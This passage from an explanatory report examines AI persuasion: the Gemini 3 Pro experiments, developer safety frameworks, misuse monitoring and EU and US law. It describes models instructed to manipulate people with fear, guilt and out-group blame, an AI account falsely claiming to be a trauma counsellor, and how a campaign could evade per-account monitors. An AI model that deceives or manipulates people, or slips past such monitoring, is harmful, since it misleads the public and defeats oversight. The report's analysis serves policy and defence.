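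A better design would send everyone the same opening text, then randomly assign those who reply to either a persuasive or a neutral conversation. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group. Reaching that number would require about 185,000 texts, assuming everyone who replied also answered a later survey. The survey should come weeks afterwards and appear unrelated to the campaign, so that people had time to hear from the other side and less reason to give the answer the chatbot had argued for.

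A lasting effect of several points, along with rising reply rates, would support the view that AI persuasion will matter. If the effect disappeared within weeks or reply rates stayed near 2%, Simon and Tadepalli would have the stronger case. To test Linch's view, a campaign could give human staff and an AI the same budget and let each find and persuade its own audience. To assess covert propaganda, researchers would need to track whether real people share the AI-written stories, since the number of articles or fake accounts is a poor measure of influence.

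## Ways to limit harmful AI persuasion

Developers, chatbot companies, online platforms and lawmakers can all limit harmful AI persuasion, at different stages from training a model to showing its text to readers. None of these limits reaches everyone, because anyone can run an open model on their own computer. Limits on how persuasive a model can be also hurt charities and health services, which need to persuade people too. Limits on falsehood, fake identities and hidden purposes burden honest users less, but they leave much of AI's influence in place.

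### Training and refusals

Developers train models to refuse some requests, but this only works if the request reveals a harmful purpose. Even then, the models that Williams and colleagues tested refused only 12.4% of requests for false stories about members of parliament. A propagandist can also ask for something a charity might request, such as a moving post about a family that lost its income when a factory closed. A model that refused such requests would mostly be refusing honest users.

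Developers can instead let a model persuade people but train or instruct it not to manipulate them. The best evidence on how much difference this makes comes from nine Google DeepMind experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements.

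Participants rated their opinion or preference from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with one of the two versions of the model or reading the control group's slanted cards. They could then act on their decision, for example by signing a petition or investing a bonus. The petitions and investments weren't real, and the researchers explained this at the end.

The percentages below come from the published counts. The first three rows include only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

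| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Invested bonus money in their chosen funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |

On policy and finance, the model told not to deceive got almost as many people to switch as the manipulative model did, so telling a model to behave better may not make it much less influential.

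On health, however, the model told not to deceive did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information it was given. People also found it much less helpful on health (2.7 out of 5) than on policy (4.3). If the safeguards are the reason, training can limit persuasion on a sensitive topic, but it also makes the model much less useful. The safeguards also didn't stop the manipulative version, which switched 55% of people.

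Akbulut and colleagues describe the AI as most effective in finance, but that is partly because the finance cards it was compared with were weak. Among people who didn't start on the opposite side, only 17% moved at least halfway to full agreement after reading the finance cards, compared with 58% after the health cards. The AI moved fewer people that far in finance (42% to 49%) than in health (50% to 59%).

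People in India responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers conclude that a test in one country may not show what a model would do in another. That caution is sensible, but their comparisons combined people who talked with the AI and people who read the cards. The differences may therefore reflect how willing people in each country are to sign petitions or spend a bonus, whether or not they talked with the AI.

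In the same study, manipulative appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while two other manipulative techniques, blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information, were associated with more. These associations don't prove cause and effect, because the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, if a developer removed only the appeals to guilt, the model might persuade just as many people.

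### The release decision

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and the safeguards they would apply if they found them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic treat persuasion quite differently in their frameworks.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the April 2026 version (Google, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and would likely cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first general release. If the model reached the threshold, Google would need safeguards and a written case that they were good enough before a public release. Akbulut and colleagues' study expands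 on tests that Google had already reported for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for it, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a 12-point shift in opinion is "substantial". Google can also consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

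By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks it tracks in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Persuasion had been one of four, alongside cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The update also limited the framework to risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion fits that criterion poorly because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it.

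Some observers objected. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with", because he saw its inclusion as one of the first version's strengths.

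In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, in a separate document written to meet legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Manipulation is one of the framework's four "systemic" risks, and the only one without severity levels. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release defends against influence operations better than testing models beforehand.

A test on paid volunteers can't show whether a campaign will reach an audience. But a company can only monitor models that run on its own servers. OpenAI has also released open models, such as GPT-oss-120b. Once people have downloaded one, the company can't see what they do with it, so testing before release is the last chance to find a problem.

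The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no threshold for persuasion. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one AI that automates research. The policy discusses manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to its users or overseers, which is a different problem from a propagandist using the model to manipulate the public. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

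Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate compliance document, published in December 2025. Anthropic says the document covers harmful manipulation and includes a tiered system for evaluating what models can do. Regulation therefore seems to have led both companies to address manipulation in their compliance documents, but not to set a threshold for it in their voluntary policies.

### Limits on the service

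A company can limit how much its chatbot writes and how fast. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, these limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, but also cut the number of checkable claims by about two thirds. Someone asking about cancer treatment would also get less information, and most people would find a chatbot useless if it took a minute and a half to write 50 words.

Such a limit makes more sense for chatbots that contact people who never asked to talk to them, as some campaign chatbots do. Even then, the sender could avoid the limit by switching to an open model.

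Companies can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Google's framework lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among its possible safeguards. Results from Akbulut and colleagues show why a monitor should look at whole accounts rather than single messages. They had a model play the human side of policy conversations and used an automated judge to check the AI's replies for manipulative techniques. The judge found a manipulative technique in 1.9% of replies when the AI was only told to help someone decide, and in 64.5% when it was told to manipulate.

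If a service sent a million ordinary replies and a manipulative campaign sent a thousand, the monitor would flag 19,000 ordinary replies and 645 campaign replies at those rates. Only about 3% of the flagged replies would come from the campaign. But among accounts with 100 replies each, an ordinary account would have about two flags and a campaign account about 65. Counting flags per account would therefore make the campaign easy to find, unless it spread its replies over many accounts.

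Real monitoring would be harder. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, experts agreed with the judge barely more than chance would predict (alpha = 0.15). The model told not to deceive also seldom used manipulative techniques with real people, although it was about as persuasive on policy. A monitor that looks for fear and guilt would miss most of a campaign that relies on facts and evidence.

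### Limits on platforms

Social networks and messaging services control access to an audience, which real campaigns find harder to get than good text. A network that removes a campaign's accounts can cut the campaign's reach there to almost nothing, however persuasive the messages are.

Platforms could use detectors to find AI text, but banning it would remove posts by the many honest people who write with AI's help, along with the propaganda. Rules against fake identities and groups of accounts secretly run by the same people would better target deception. For example, an AI account on ChangeMyView falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor, which would have been just as dishonest if a person had written it.

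Platforms can't do much about websites they don't own. A social network can block links to sites like DC Weekly, but it has to keep finding the new ones. DC Weekly's operators soon replaced their site with others.

### The law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It also covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

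These conditions protect ordinary advertising and health campaigns, but they also make the ban hard to apply to political persuasion. A regulator would have to show that a chatbot impaired voters' decisions and probably caused significant harm. A chatbot that changed opinions with accurate but one-sided facts would probably not break Article 5.

Article 50 deals with disclosure. As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties:

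- Providers must design chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect.
- Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The last exception is sensible for newspapers, but a propaganda site could claim it by naming an editor. A bigger weakness is that disclosing AI authorship does little to reduce persuasion, whereas revealing the chatbot's secret instructions had a large effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A duty to disclose who is paying for a chatbot and what it has been instructed to achieve would probably protect people better. It should also burden honest organisations less, because they aren't hiding their goals. Whether a model discloses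 that it is an AI also depends on its operator's instructions.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter would probably not apply to someone who tunes a small open model for persuasion.

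The United States has no general ban like Article 5. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Propaganda usually harms many people gradually, so it would rarely meet this threshold.

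An older California law addresses harmful persuasion more directly. Since July 2019, it has prohibited using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing the bot, which would probably reduce its persuasive effect only slightly.

### Persuasiveness or falsehood

Lawmakers and developers can limit how much a model changes people's minds, whatever it says, or they can let it persuade but require its claims to be true. They can apply either limit at several of the points above, but the two would affect honest users very differently.

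A cap on persuasiveness would weaken the chatbots that raised donations to a malaria charity and interest in bowel cancer screening. Google's threshold avoids this by counting only persuasion that leads to severe harm, but Google then has to predict who will use a model's persuasive ability and for what, as well as test how persuasive the model is.

Charities and health bodies would lose much less from a limit on falsehood, since they shouldn't be making false claims anyway. A propagandist might not lose much either. In the most persuasive set-up from Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* experiments, the AI made about seven inaccurate claims per conversation. If each claim adds about 0.3 points, as the comparison of prompts suggests, removing them would only reduce the effect from about 16 points to 14.

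The reason to limit false claims is that it leaves people better informed, even if they are nearly as likely to be persuaded. For a general-purpose chatbot, this seems better than capping length, which removes true claims along with false ones. But someone has to decide what is false, which is easier for claims about a vaccine's side effects than for claims about the likely results of a tax cut.

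A limit on false statements also doesn't cover what a model leaves out. One of the invented supplements in Akbulut and colleagues' health task was described as reducing inflammation by more than 95% within two hours, but its long-term effects were unknown. A model could recommend it by mentioning only the first fact, without saying anything false. US drug advertising rules address this problem by requiring companies to present the main risks along with the benefits. A similar rule for AI advice on health and money would add information instead of removing it. Such a rule would be much harder to write for politics, where people disagree about which facts a fair account has to include.
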